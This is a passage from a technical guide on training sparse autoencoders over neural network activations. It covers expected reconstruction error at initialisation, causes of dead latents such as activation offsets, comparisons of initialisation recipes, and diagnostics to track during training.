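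3. The overlap $y \cdot \hat{y}$ is the sum of $z_j\,(w_j \cdot y)$. For an active latent the two factors are the same number, so the overlap equals the sum of squares, $r \lVert y \rVert^2$.
4. The squared length of the output is $\sum_j z_j^2$ plus the cross terms $z_i z_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$. The first part is $r \lVert y \rVert^2$ again. The cross terms don't cancel, because all the active directions lean towards $y$ and so lean slightly towards one another. They add $r^2 \lVert y \rVert^2$.

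Dividing by $\lVert y \rVert^2$ gives

$$\text{FVU} \approx 1 - 2r + r + r^2 = 1 - r + r^2.$$

The result is easier to interpret as $(1 - r)^2 + r$. The first term arises because the output's component along $y$ is $r$ times as long as it should be. The second term is noise at right angles to $y$, from directions that only partly match $y$.

With $n = 4d$ the FVU is 3, and with $n = 8d$ it is 13. A ReLU SAE with unit-length weights therefore starts far worse than a constant guess, and wider ones start even worse. This happens even when the code is correct, because half of the latents are active on every token and their combined output overshoots the input.

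### The same dictionary with TopK

TopK changes only the sum of squares. Let $m$ be the mean square of the $k$ largest of $n$ standard normal draws. The surviving squares add up to $s \lVert y \rVert^2$, where $s = km/d$, and the same steps give

$$\text{FVU} \approx 1 - s + s^2.$$

Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\varphi$ its density. A standard normal draw exceeds the cut-off $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ with probability $k/n$, and $m \approx 1 + t_k\,\varphi(t_k)\,n/k$. For $d = 512$, $n = 2048$ and $k = 64$, $t_k$ is 1.86 and $m$ is 5.2, so $s$ is 0.65 and the FVU is 0.77.

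An untrained SAE explains 23% of the variance in this example because TopK picks the latents whose directions happen to fit each input. The expression $1 - s + s^2$ is never below 0.75. It exceeds 1 when $s$ is above 1, which happens in small host models with a large $k$.

A change of scale improves the result for free. If we multiply the latents' output by $c$, the FVU becomes

$$1 - 2cs + c^2(s + s^2).$$

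The best scale is $c = 1/(1+s)$, which leaves an FVU of $1/(1+s)$, or 0.61 in the example. In an SAE, $c$ is the length of an encoder row times the length of a decoder column, so shortening the encoder rows can bring $c$ to this value while the decoder columns stay at unit length.

If the encoder directions are unrelated to the decoder directions, the overlap with $y$ averages zero and only the noise remains. The FVU is then $1 + c^2 s$, or 1.65 in the example with unit lengths. An initial FVU near 1.65 rather than 0.77 is a quick sign that the code did not copy the transpose.

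### Where real activations depart from the assumptions

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives evidence of this from SAEs whose decoders were frozen at random while everything else was trained. These SAEs explained 27% of the variance when the frozen directions were uniform, and 43% when the directions followed the covariance of the activations. The two scores would have been the same if the activations varied equally in all directions. Both were measured after training, when an SAE with a trained decoder reached 81%, so they don't show what an SAE scores at initialisation.

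The steps above use the length of $y$ but not its direction, because a uniformly random dictionary has no preferred direction. Averaged over random dictionaries, the formulas therefore hold for any centred activations, however unequally their variance is spread across directions. An unequal spread only makes the score from a single draw less predictable. Even if all the variance lay along one line, the example SAE's score would stay within a few hundredths of 0.77 in most draws.

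At a centred random start, doubling the length of $y$ doubles the output, so the ratio of error to distance is about the same on every token. The pooled and per-token FVU therefore agree.

The offset is a much larger departure. If both biases are zero, the SAE encodes $x$ itself instead of $x - \mu$, and its squared error is about $(1 - s + s^2)\lVert x \rVert^2$. The pooled FVU is then

$$(1 - s + s^2)(1 + \gamma^2).$$

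With $\gamma = 3$, the example SAE starts at a centred FVU of 7.7 instead of 0.77. The uncentred FVU stays at 0.77 for any offset, so it is the better definition for checking the weights when the biases are zero.

If the code adds the mean to the output but doesn't subtract it from the input, the latents reconstruct part of the mean a second time. The FVU is then $1 - s + s^2 + \gamma^2(s + s^2)$, which is 10.4 in the example. An SAE that outputs zero has a similar FVU of 10, but its L0 is 0, while the L0 with the missing subtraction is 64.

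The formulas fail in three further situations:

- Latent directions that come from the data instead of a random draw fit the activations better than chance, so $s$ is larger than the formula says.
- With BatchTopK, long activations take more than $k$ latents and short ones fewer, so $s$ differs between tokens.
- Non-zero encoder biases enter the latent activations directly, and the sums of squares above no longer apply.

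### Why many latents are dead at step zero

FVU can be normal even when some latents are never used. In the example with zero biases, the uncentred FVU is about 0.77 both when every latent is selected for some tokens and when the same 64 latents are selected for every token. Telling these cases apart requires a separate count of the latents that are used.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace most of this early death to the offset. With zero biases, the pre-activation of latent $i$, with encoder direction $w_i$, splits in two:

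$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every token, while the signal depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is always near 1000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that coordinate gets a shift of +10 and is active on every token, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and is never active. Whether a latent is active depends on the text only if its weight on that coordinate is close to zero.

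The share of latents that this kills follows from the offset ratio:

1. Encoder directions are random and of length 1, so the shifts vary across latents like a normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.
2. For one latent, the signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations.
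3. Among $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. For 100,000 tokens $C$ is 4.26.
4. A latent never gets above zero if its shift is more negative than the largest signal can make up for.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, and the fraction of latents that the ReLU keeps permanently at zero is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

TopK raises the bar, because a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest on at least one token. When the offset is large, the latents with the largest shifts win almost every time, and the bar sits at the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed. This is $t_k$ standard deviations above zero, so the fraction of dead latents becomes

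$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $n = 8192$ and $k = 64$, $t_k$ is 2.42. With $\gamma = 3$, the first formula gives $\Phi(-1.42)$, or 8%, and the second gives $\Phi(1.00)$, or 84%, which includes the 8%. As the offset grows, the first fraction approaches one half and the second approaches $1 - k/n$, which is 99.2% here. The second formula assumes the bar is nearly fixed, and on synthetic data it was accurate only for offset ratios above about 3.

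The number of tokens matters too, since a latent that doesn't activate on 10,000 tokens may activate somewhere in a million. At $\gamma = 3$, the ReLU formula gives a death rate of 11% for 10,000 tokens and 6% for a million. Simon and colleagues found that measured death rates level off at around 100,000 tokens, so that is a sensible sample size.

The same study computed $\gamma$ and counted dead latents at initialisation on real activations from 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, with no fitted parameters. This strongly supports the mechanism, although a rank correlation tests only the ordering. The combinations come from 19 models, and layers of one model resemble each other, so they are not independent. Only 87 of these combinations are from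 language models.

The predicted percentages are less reliable than the ordering. In some layers of protein models, the ReLU formula overestimates death by 5 to 15%, because the signal has heavier tails than a normal distribution and an occasional extreme token activates a latent that the formula counts as dead. The TopK formula can predict too few dead latents when a few directions hold nearly all the variance, because latents that don't align with those directions never reach the top k, even without an offset. In Evo1, a genomic model where 4 of 4096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, centring reduced the share of dead latents at step zero only from 96% to 73%.

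Dead latents are a milder problem in language models. Without centring, 33% of the latents were dead at step zero in the last layer tested in GPT-2, and 4% were dead in layer 2 of Pythia-70M. Centring reduced both figures to zero.

The offset ratio $\gamma$ can be computed on raw activations or after LayerNorm, which rescales each token's activation to a standard length. On real activations, Simon and colleagues use the LayerNorm version, for good reason. With zero biases, lengthening a token's activation multiplies all its pre-activations by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But a few very long activations inflate the raw standard deviations and hide the offset. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the raw ratio was even negatively correlated with death across layers.

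Their $\gamma$ can't be used in $1 + \gamma^2$, because the FVU depends on the raw activations. In GPT-2 the ratio after LayerNorm is typically 2.5 times the raw one. A layer with a ratio of 3 after LayerNorm would then have a raw ratio of 1.2, and an SAE that outputs zero would have an FVU of 2.4 instead of 10. The raw ratio belongs in the FVU formulas and the normalised one in the death formulas, unless the SAE trains on normalised activations.

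### Choosing the decoder bias

Published recipes differ in how they initialise the decoder bias. In *Training SAEs*, a practitioner's guide, Stevens starts it at zero and advises against worrying about the data mean, since the SAE can learn it during training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) starts both the encoder and decoder biases at zero. The pseudocode in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets the decoder bias to the data mean, and Gao and colleagues set it to the geometric median.

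The size of the offset explains the disagreement. Simon and colleagues found that centring changed little in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, where the offset is small, and Stevens's advice is harmless in such cases. When the offset is large, the bias must change a lot during training, and many latents stay dead until it has. Starting the bias at the offset takes almost no extra work, so I see no good reason to start it at zero.

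The choice between mean and median is less obvious, because the mean gives the better FVU but the median can give far fewer dead latents. Simon and colleagues found the mean and median nearly identical on 15 of their 19 models. On the other four, a few tokens with extreme norms pulled the mean away from the typical activation. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of the latents were dead at step zero without centring, 89% with the mean and none with the median. The median is the safer default, despite its slightly higher FVU. Simon and colleagues' estimate used only 500 tokens.

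Experience with GPT-2 small gives weaker support for the same conclusion. The post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that starting from the geometric median seemed to help avoid uninterpretable latents that were active on most tokens. Those latents had made the statistics of earlier runs look deceptively good. The post adds that the mean may have worked just as well.

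### Choosing the weights

Most recent recipes initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) explains that they do this so each latent starts by detecting roughly the direction it writes. Gao and colleagues found that this initialisation substantially lowers the final error and, together with an extra loss term for dead latents, accounts for most of the reduction in dead latents. The two matrices can diverge once training begins.

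The lengths of the weights vary more between recipes. This table applies the formulas above to two SAEs, with the decoder bias at the mean and the encoder bias at zero:

| Starting weights | $d = 512$, $n = 2048$, $k = 64$ | $d = 4096$, $n = 131{,}072$, $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed, all lengths 1 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Transposed, best scale $1/(1+s)$ | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Transposed, output as long as the input | 0.75 | 1.37 |
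| Encoder uniform within $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, decoder its normalised transpose | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Independent, all lengths 1 | 1.65 | 1.11 |
| Independent, PyTorch's default weights | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The third row shows the scheme of Gao and colleagues, who scale the encoder so that reconstructions have the same length as the inputs. The scale is then $1/\sqrt{s + s^2}$ and the FVU is $2 - 2\sqrt{s/(1+s)}$. This exceeds 1 when $s$ is below one third, because the scheme scales an output that is mostly noise to the length of the input. In the limit of infinitely many latents, every input has latents that match it exactly, so only the length of the output is wrong and the scheme is optimal, as Gao and colleagues note. At realistic widths, an initial FVU of 1.37 is not a sign of a bug.

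A high FVU at step zero doesn't mean the SAE is bad. In ablations on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that length matching made no difference to the final error when the encoder started as the transpose of the decoder, and increased it slightly when it didn't. The step-zero FVU is useful for checking that the code works as intended, but it shouldn't be a target for tuning.

The fourth row uses the initialisation from *Decided at the Margin*. A uniform draw within $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ gives encoder rows a length of about 0.58, which happens to be close to the best scale for the smaller SAE. That study's biases are zero, so its own pooled scores would start higher by a factor of $1 + \gamma^2$. In the last row, PyTorch's default divides by the square root of the number of latents, which makes the decoder columns short. The latents therefore add almost nothing, and the score is close to that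 of a constant output.

OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, the documentation for a training library, recommends finding the starting length by grid search. This is a sensible alternative when the formulas don't apply because of the sparsity rule or the biases.

Another approach takes the directions from the data. In the version Stevens describes, each encoder row is a blend of a centred activation and a random vector, for example with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the decoder is the encoder's transpose. But if activations have a typical length of $\sqrt{d}$ and the code normalises only the decoder, the encoder rows in the smaller SAE are about 18 units long, and the FVU starts above 300.

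### Encoder biases with a target firing rate

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the start that Anthropic's interpretability team used for JumpReLU SAEs. In the notation used here, it has four parts:

- the decoder weights are uniform within $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$;
- the encoder is the decoder's transpose times $d/n$;
- the decoder bias is zero;
- each encoder bias is a constant, chosen on a sample of data so that its latent is active on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of tokens.

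About 10,000 latents are therefore active on each token at step zero, and the sparsity penalty increases from zero throughout training. Conerly and colleagues think the biases are important for avoiding dead latents, but say they did not extensively ablate their choices. The mechanism described earlier supports their view, because a bias fitted to each latent's own pre-activations cancels that latent's shift, whatever the offset. The output still lacks the mean, which contributes about $\gamma^2$ to the pooled FVU until the decoder bias learns the mean.

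The recipe needs changing for small SAEs. With 2048 latents the target rate would be 4.9, but the highest possible rate is 1, where a latent is active on every token. Any target well below $n$ active latents per token would serve the same purpose.

Using the transpose also requires the SAE to read and reconstruct the same activations. For networks that read one site and predict another, Conerly and colleagues draw the encoder independently, and the initial FVU should be near or above that of a constant output. Their page corrects an earlier version that gave the decoder's bound as $1/d$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a host with 512 dimensions, that error makes the initial decoder weights about 23 times too small.

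### Reading the result

The table is for a TopK SAE with $d = 512$, $n = 2048$ and $k = 64$, unit-length weights and a raw offset ratio of 3. For any other SAE, the expected values follow from its own $s$ and $\gamma$. Differences of a few hundredths from the expected value are normal for scores near 1, and the normal difference grows in proportion to the score.

| Pooled FVU at step zero | Likely cause | Fix |
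|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | The code computes the uncentred FVU | Divide by the squared distance from the mean |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Normal start with a transposed encoder and a centred bias | None |
| 1.0 | Latents silent, or decoder weights very small | Check L0, thresholds and column lengths; harmless if the small weights are deliberate |
| Between 1 and 2, latents nearly silent | Geometric-median bias in a host with a few extreme tokens | None; rescore without those tokens to confirm |
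| 1.65 | Encoder independent of the decoder | Copy the transpose after normalising the decoder |
| 3, with L0 near 1024 | The code applies the ReLU but not TopK | Apply TopK before decoding |
| 7.7 | Both biases at zero | Set the decoder bias to the geometric median |
| 10, with L0 of 0 | The output is zero | Check that the latents and the bias reach the output |
| 10.4, with L0 of 64 | The code adds the mean to the output without subtracting it from the input | Subtract the decoder bias before encoding |
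| Hundreds or more | Encoder rows or decoder columns far too long | Rescale the weights |
| Any value, with most latents dead on 100,000 tokens | Large offset, or a mean distorted by extreme tokens | Set the decoder bias to the geometric median; if the latents stay dead, check whether a few directions hold most of the variance |

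## Reading the score during early training

The FVU of an SAE usually drops steeply at the start of training and then slowly for the rest of the run. Most of the steep drop comes from fitting the scale, the mean and a few high-variance directions, which uses only a small part of the dictionary. An early FVU is therefore weak evidence about the latents.

### Scale, mean and high-variance directions

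The scale of the output is the easiest error to correct. In the previous section's TopK example, with 512 dimensions, 2048 latents and $k = 64$, the right scale lowers the FVU from 0.77 to 0.61 without changing any direction. A ReLU SAE of the same width starts at an FVU of 3, and rescaling alone would bring it to 0.33. This is lower than the TopK SAE's FVU, but half of the ReLU SAE's latents are still active on every token. When the L1 penalty then lowers the L0, the FVU can rise again, which is normal.

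The mean matters if the decoder bias starts far from it. In synthetic experiments, Simon and colleagues found that the latents learn the mean long before the bias does. Latents aligned with the mean become active on every input and reproduce the mean within about 100,000 steps. The FVU can then fall below 1 even though the bias has hardly moved. Under TopK, these latents take up some of the $k$ places on every token, but this barely changes the score. Losing one place out of 32 raises the FVU of an SAE with 131,072 latents by only 0.002, according to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 activations.

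After the mean come the directions of highest variance. A calculation for a linear autoencoder, with the encoder tied to the decoder's transpose, gives the reason. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along principal component $i$, and $u_i$ the fraction of that component that the output reproduces. The FVU is $\sum_i \lambda_i (1-u_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i$, and gradient descent with small steps gives

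$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 8\lambda_i\,u_i(1-u_i).$$

Each $u_i$ follows an S-shaped curve whose speed is proportional to the variance. The toy host from the first section has variances of 9 and 1. If both fractions start at 0.01, the FVU starts at 0.98. By the time the first component is 99% learned, the second is at 3% and the FVU is 0.095. The second component takes nine times as long as the first to reach 99%, and learning it lowers the FVU by less than 0.1.

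There is little evidence for this stage in real SAEs. The calculation leaves out the sparsity rule and assumes plain gradient descent. Most SAE recipes use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient and so weakens the link between variance and learning speed. The order is plausible, but the factor of nine shouldn't be taken literally. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides some indirect support. Its frozen-decoder SAEs explained more than half as much variance as a fully trained SAE when their random directions followed the activations' covariance.

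### The slow part of the curve

After that, the structure left to learn appears on few tokens. Suppose a property is present on one token in a million, and a latent for it removes 5% of the squared distance from the mean on those tokens. A run of 410 million tokens contains about 410 examples of the property. Learning the latent lowers the FVU by 0.00000005, and learning ten thousand such latents lowers it by 0.0005. An SAE can therefore learn a lot while its FVU curve looks flat. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could predict labelled properties of text, such as sentiment, and found that the scores of several GPT-4 SAEs on this test improved throughout training.

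Their best-known results on the slow part are fits of error against compute and number of latents. They date from 2024 and are still a useful reference for how slowly the FVU falls. For the best SAE at each compute budget on GPT-4 activations, the fit is

$$\text{FVU} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own. This gives 0.41 at $C = 10^{-9}$, 0.31 at $10^{-7}$ and 0.24 at $10^{-5}$. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about a third of the error above the constant 0.09. The fit connects different SAEs, with more latents at larger budgets, so it doesn't predict the curve of any single run.

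A second fit describes SAEs trained to convergence:

$$\text{FVU} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

Only the first term shrinks as the number of latents grows. At $k = 32$, the formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 latents, and the second term accounts for 0.20 of that. Increasing the number of latents 128-fold cuts the first term from 0.22 to 0.10.

The constant terms are extrapolations, not measured limits. The second fit gives a floor above 0.09 for every practical $k$, but an SAE trained on a limited budget cannot do better than the best converged ones, so at least one of the two constants is not a true floor. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, and suggest that unstructured noise in the activations might explain it. A later section covers what makes up the remaining error.

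Wider SAEs also take longer to converge. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE with sixteen times as many latents needs five to six times as many tokens. In one sweep from 2048 to 65,536 latents, convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, usually with fewer needed at higher learning rates. Gao and colleagues point out that this sublinear growth must eventually break down, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

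More recent studies often stop much earlier. Simon and colleagues used about 410 million tokens for most SAEs on real activations, and Chaudhry and colleagues used about 205 million for SAEs with 4096 latents and 400 million for those with 131,072. These SAEs were not necessarily undertrained, because Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments, about 16 to 32 times the size of the others' batches. Larger batches mean fewer updates per token, so a token count from one batch size is a poor threshold for another.

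### A good score with most latents dead

The second fit also gives an estimate of how much dead latents raise the FVU. If 80% of 131,072 latents are dead and the rest perform as well as a fully used SAE of that smaller size, the FVU rises from 0.34 to 0.40 at $k = 128$ and from 0.42 to 0.48 at $k = 32$. These increases are small enough that an SAE's FVU curve can look normal even when four fifths of its latents are dead.

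Chaudhry and colleagues report real cases. They compare TopK with their own design, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), which adds to the squared error an L1 penalty with a separate weight for each latent and an L2 penalty on the latent activations. They argue that when many decoder directions are similar, a small change in the input can abruptly change the best set of active latents under an L1 penalty. A one-layer encoder can't reproduce such jumps, so, they argue, it stops using the unstable latents, which die.

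The experiments cover three settings:

- **Synthetic data:** 256 dimensions and 1024 known directions, with 16 present in each activation. A parameter $\rho$ controls how much of a shared direction is mixed into all of them.
- **Pythia-70M, layer 3:** 4096 latents, 25,000 steps and three random seeds.
- **Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16:** 131,072 latents and 100,000 steps.

The table gives the final variance explained, in the residual-variance form, and the share of dead latents.

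| Activations | L0, about | TopK explained | TopK dead | AEN-SAE explained | AEN-SAE dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, $\rho = 0.9$ | 16 | 0.470 | 97.7% | 0.507 | 40.9% |
| Synthetic, $\rho = 0.9$ | 32 | 0.547 | 96.5% | 0.665 | 41.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 0.680 | 2.3% | 0.632 | 6.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 0.760 | 13.9% | 0.719 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 0.904 | 12.0% | 0.854 | 3.1% |
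| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.505 | 88.0% | 0.199 | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 0.580 | 80.2% | 0.400 | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 0.656 | 80.3% | 0.469 | 39.3% |

On Llama at an L0 of 128, TopK explains more variance with about 26,000 live latents than the AEN-SAE does with about 80,000, so the share of live latents can't serve as a quality score on its own either. Live latents can also be used very unevenly. On Pythia-70M at the same L0, a tenth of the TopK latents accounts for 86% of the activity, compared with 48% for the AEN-SAE.

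The death rates are higher than is typical of a well-prepared TopK SAE. The decoder bias starts at zero, and none of the designs uses an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Chaudhry and colleagues chose this setup to equalise compute and isolate the effect of their penalties. Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss and initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and only 7% of the latents were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents.

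The synthetic result also has a simpler explanation than similar directions, which is that the activations have a large mean. Each activation is a sum of 16 directions with an average weight of 2. At $\rho = 0.9$, the shared part gives the activations a mean of length about 30, while their total variance is about 12. The offset ratio is therefore about 9, compared with about 0.1 at $\rho = 0$. With a zero bias and an offset ratio of 9, the formulas in the previous section predict that 95% of latents are dead at step zero under TopK with $k = 16$, and 32% under a plain ReLU. These are close to the final rates of 98% for TopK and 41% for the AEN-SAE, which uses a ReLU. The experiment varies the offset together with the similarity, so it doesn't show which one kills the latents.

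The measured counts don't depend on the proposed mechanism, but there are more reasons to be cautious about the mechanism itself. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents to a heavier penalty on very active ones, but their formula gives those latents a *lighter* penalty. Their stability theorem is also loose at the settings they use. With an L2 strength of 0.0001, it allows an input change of length 1 to change the ideal latent activations by up to 35.

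### How dead latents revive

A dead latent receives no gradient through the reconstruction error, so it can revive only if other parameters change. Simon and colleagues studied how this happens on synthetic activations with 50 dimensions and 100 known feature directions, five present at a time. They added a constant offset to one coordinate to set $\gamma$, and trained TopK SAEs with 100 latents and $k = 5$ for up to 2 million steps.

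At $\gamma = 20$, latents that are dead only because TopK does not select them revive within about 200,000 steps. The activations of the selected latents shrink during training, so the others need smaller activations to be selected. Latents that the ReLU sets to zero recover much more slowly, and some are still dead after 2 million steps.

Freezing the decoder bias separates the two mechanisms. The latents that had lost the competition revived almost exactly as before. The latents that the ReLU had zeroed, which only a change in the bias can revive, stayed dead for the whole run, and their pre-activations did not change.

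Reviving latents that lost the competition can also kill some of the winners. The winners first grow large enough to reproduce the mean, then shrink, some to below zero, where the ReLU silences them. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset half of the revivals. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, they offset nearly all of them, so the total number of dead latents stays flat while individual latents keep changing state. In layer 37 of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents that lost the competition fell by 79 percentage points while the share silenced by the ReLU rose by 76. Counting the two kinds of dead latents separately reveals this turnover, and requires only each latent's largest pre-activation over the evaluation sample.

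### Why the bias learns slowly

The bias takes much longer to approach the mean when $\gamma$ is large. In the synthetic runs, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps for $\gamma$ up to 5. After 2 million steps, it had reached only about 90% for $\gamma = 20$, and only 50 to 70% for $\gamma$ of 30 or more. In the runs with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead at the end.

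Simon and colleagues identify two causes of the bias's slow approach to the mean. The gradient of an encoder weight includes the input as a factor, so it grows with the mean, while the gradient of the bias does not. Latents can therefore reproduce a large mean after small changes in their weights. This removes most of the error that was driving the bias towards the mean. At $\gamma = 20$, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps with every other parameter frozen, but was only at 87% after a million steps of normal training.

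The absolute size of the mean matters too. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and layer 9 of ESM3, a protein language model, both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 after LayerNorm, and their autoencoders start with about 98% of latents dead. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

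A rough calculation explains why AlphaFold3 made no progress. Adam moves a parameter by about the learning rate per step, so 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 can move a bias coordinate by about 100. A mean of length 80,000 in 384 dimensions has coordinates of typical size 4000. Dividing all the activations by a constant would shorten the distance the bias has to move without changing $\gamma$ or the FVU, but starting the bias at the mean is simpler.

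### What the auxiliary loss repairs

The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use, AuxK, gives dead latents a task of their own. It works as follows:

1. Flag as dead every latent that has not been active for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ of the main reconstruction.
3. Use the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error.
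4. Add $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ to the training loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

The AuxK loss adds about 10% to the computation needed for training. On GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally declined in runs that used AuxK, a transposed encoder or both, so an early spike is not a reason to stop a run.

AuxK is less useful against a large offset. In the version Simon and colleagues tested, a ReLU comes before the auxiliary reconstruction, so latents with negative pre-activations get no gradient from it. AuxK didn't speed up the bias at any $\gamma$ they tried. It did prevent new deaths, by keeping the pre-activations of latents that had lost the competition from falling below zero. This worked up to $\gamma = 20$ but failed at 30, where most of the silenced latents had been dead from the start.

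### Centring

Starting the bias at the centre of the activations avoids the wait. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, the centred runs had almost no dead latents at any point, and their reconstruction error was about a tenth of that in the uncentred runs. The cosine similarity between each known feature and its closest latent averaged 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. AuxK took about 800,000 steps to reach a similar number of dead latents.

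Simon and colleagues tested real activations from layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8. About 75% of the latents were dead at the end of uncentred training, 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. They also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them well. A centred SAE with 2048 latents found 100 of them, while an uncentred one with 8192 found 73. Centring at 8192 latents raised the count to 127.

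Rescaling each activation with LayerNorm also reduced the share of dead latents in ESM3, to about 20%, but the SAE then found fewer concepts than the uncentred baseline. Reviving latents doesn't necessarily make them useful, so a remedy shouldn't be judged only by the number of dead latents.

Centring can't prevent the dead latents that training causes. With a very strong L1 penalty, a centred ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 had no dead latents at the start of training and about 80% dead at the end.

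### When variance lies in very few directions

Centring was not enough to prevent dead latents for Evo1, the genomic model with nearly all its variance in four principal components. About 58% of the latents were still dead after training, because latents aligned with those components activate in place of the others on nearly every input.

Effective rank measures this concentration. If $p_i$ is component $i$'s share of the variance, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. It equals $d$ when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. The toy host, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, has an effective rank of 1.4. Simon and colleagues compute it after LayerNorm and recommend whitening when it is below about 2% of $d$. Judging by their data, this threshold is more a warning sign than a rule. Of eight models whose worst layer was below 2%, five still had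 more than 20% of latents dead at the start after centring, but the other three had at most 2.3%. The layers tested in GPT-2 and the Pythia models all had effective ranks above 30% of $d$.

PCA whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to a variance of 1. It eliminated all the remaining dead latents at step zero in every model tested. Partial whitening was enough in Evo1, where dead latents disappeared once the exponent on each variance fell from 1 to about 0.4. Rescaling the original coordinates without rotating them only reduced the share of dead latents from 73% to 49%, because the coordinates stayed correlated.

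Whitening changes what the SAE learns, because an error in a minor direction now counts as much as an equal relative error in a major one. It also changes the score. In the toy host, an output that reproduces only PC1 has an FVU of 0.10 on the original activations and 0.50 on the whitened ones. Comparing the SAE with an unwhitened one therefore requires first mapping its reconstructions back to the original activation space. According to Simon and colleagues, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* that the reweighting improves results on SAEBench.

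Active Subspace Initialization changes only the starting weights, not the activations. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for attention outputs, which had effective ranks of 1000 to 2400 in the models studied. As Simon and colleagues describe it, the method projects the initial encoder and decoder onto the leading principal components, 768 by default. Its main advantage over whitening is that it leaves the loss unchanged.

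In the worst layers that Simon and colleagues examined, the effective rank was only 3 to 31. Projecting onto 768 components left one direction dominant and revived few latents. On Evo1, only projections onto one or two components gave low death rates, but these start the whole dictionary on a line or in a plane. Whitening is safer in such extreme cases, and the projection is worth trying when the concentration is milder.

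### What to log beside the FVU

Four further measurements cover the failures above. All of them should use the same held-out tokens every time.

The measured share of live latents depends on the size of the window used to check for activity. A latent that is active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of appearing dead in a window of 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues use a window of 256,000 examples and Gao and colleagues use one of 10 million tokens, so their training-time counts are not comparable.

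**L0.** TopK fixes it, but in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs a falling FVU may only mean that more latents are active.

The **norm ratio of output to input** is the root-mean-square length of the outputs divided by that of the activations, after subtracting the mean from both. If rescaling the output can't reduce the error any further, the squared ratio equals $1 - \text{FVU}$, so the ideal ratio for an SAE with an FVU of 0.2 is 0.89, not 1. A higher ratio means that the output is too long, and a lower one means that it has shrunk. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of 128, Chaudhry and colleagues measured ratios of 0.954 for TopK and 0.876 for the AEN-SAE, where the formula gives 0.951 and 0.924. Their ratio uses L1 norms and no centring, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that only the AEN-SAE shrinks its output.

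Dividing the squared distance between the bias and the mean by the total variance puts it on the same scale as the FVU. If this ratio stays large while the FVU falls, latents are reconstructing the part of the mean that the bias should supply. When $\gamma$ is high, that is a reason to restart with a centred bias instead of training for longer.

### When to compare two runs

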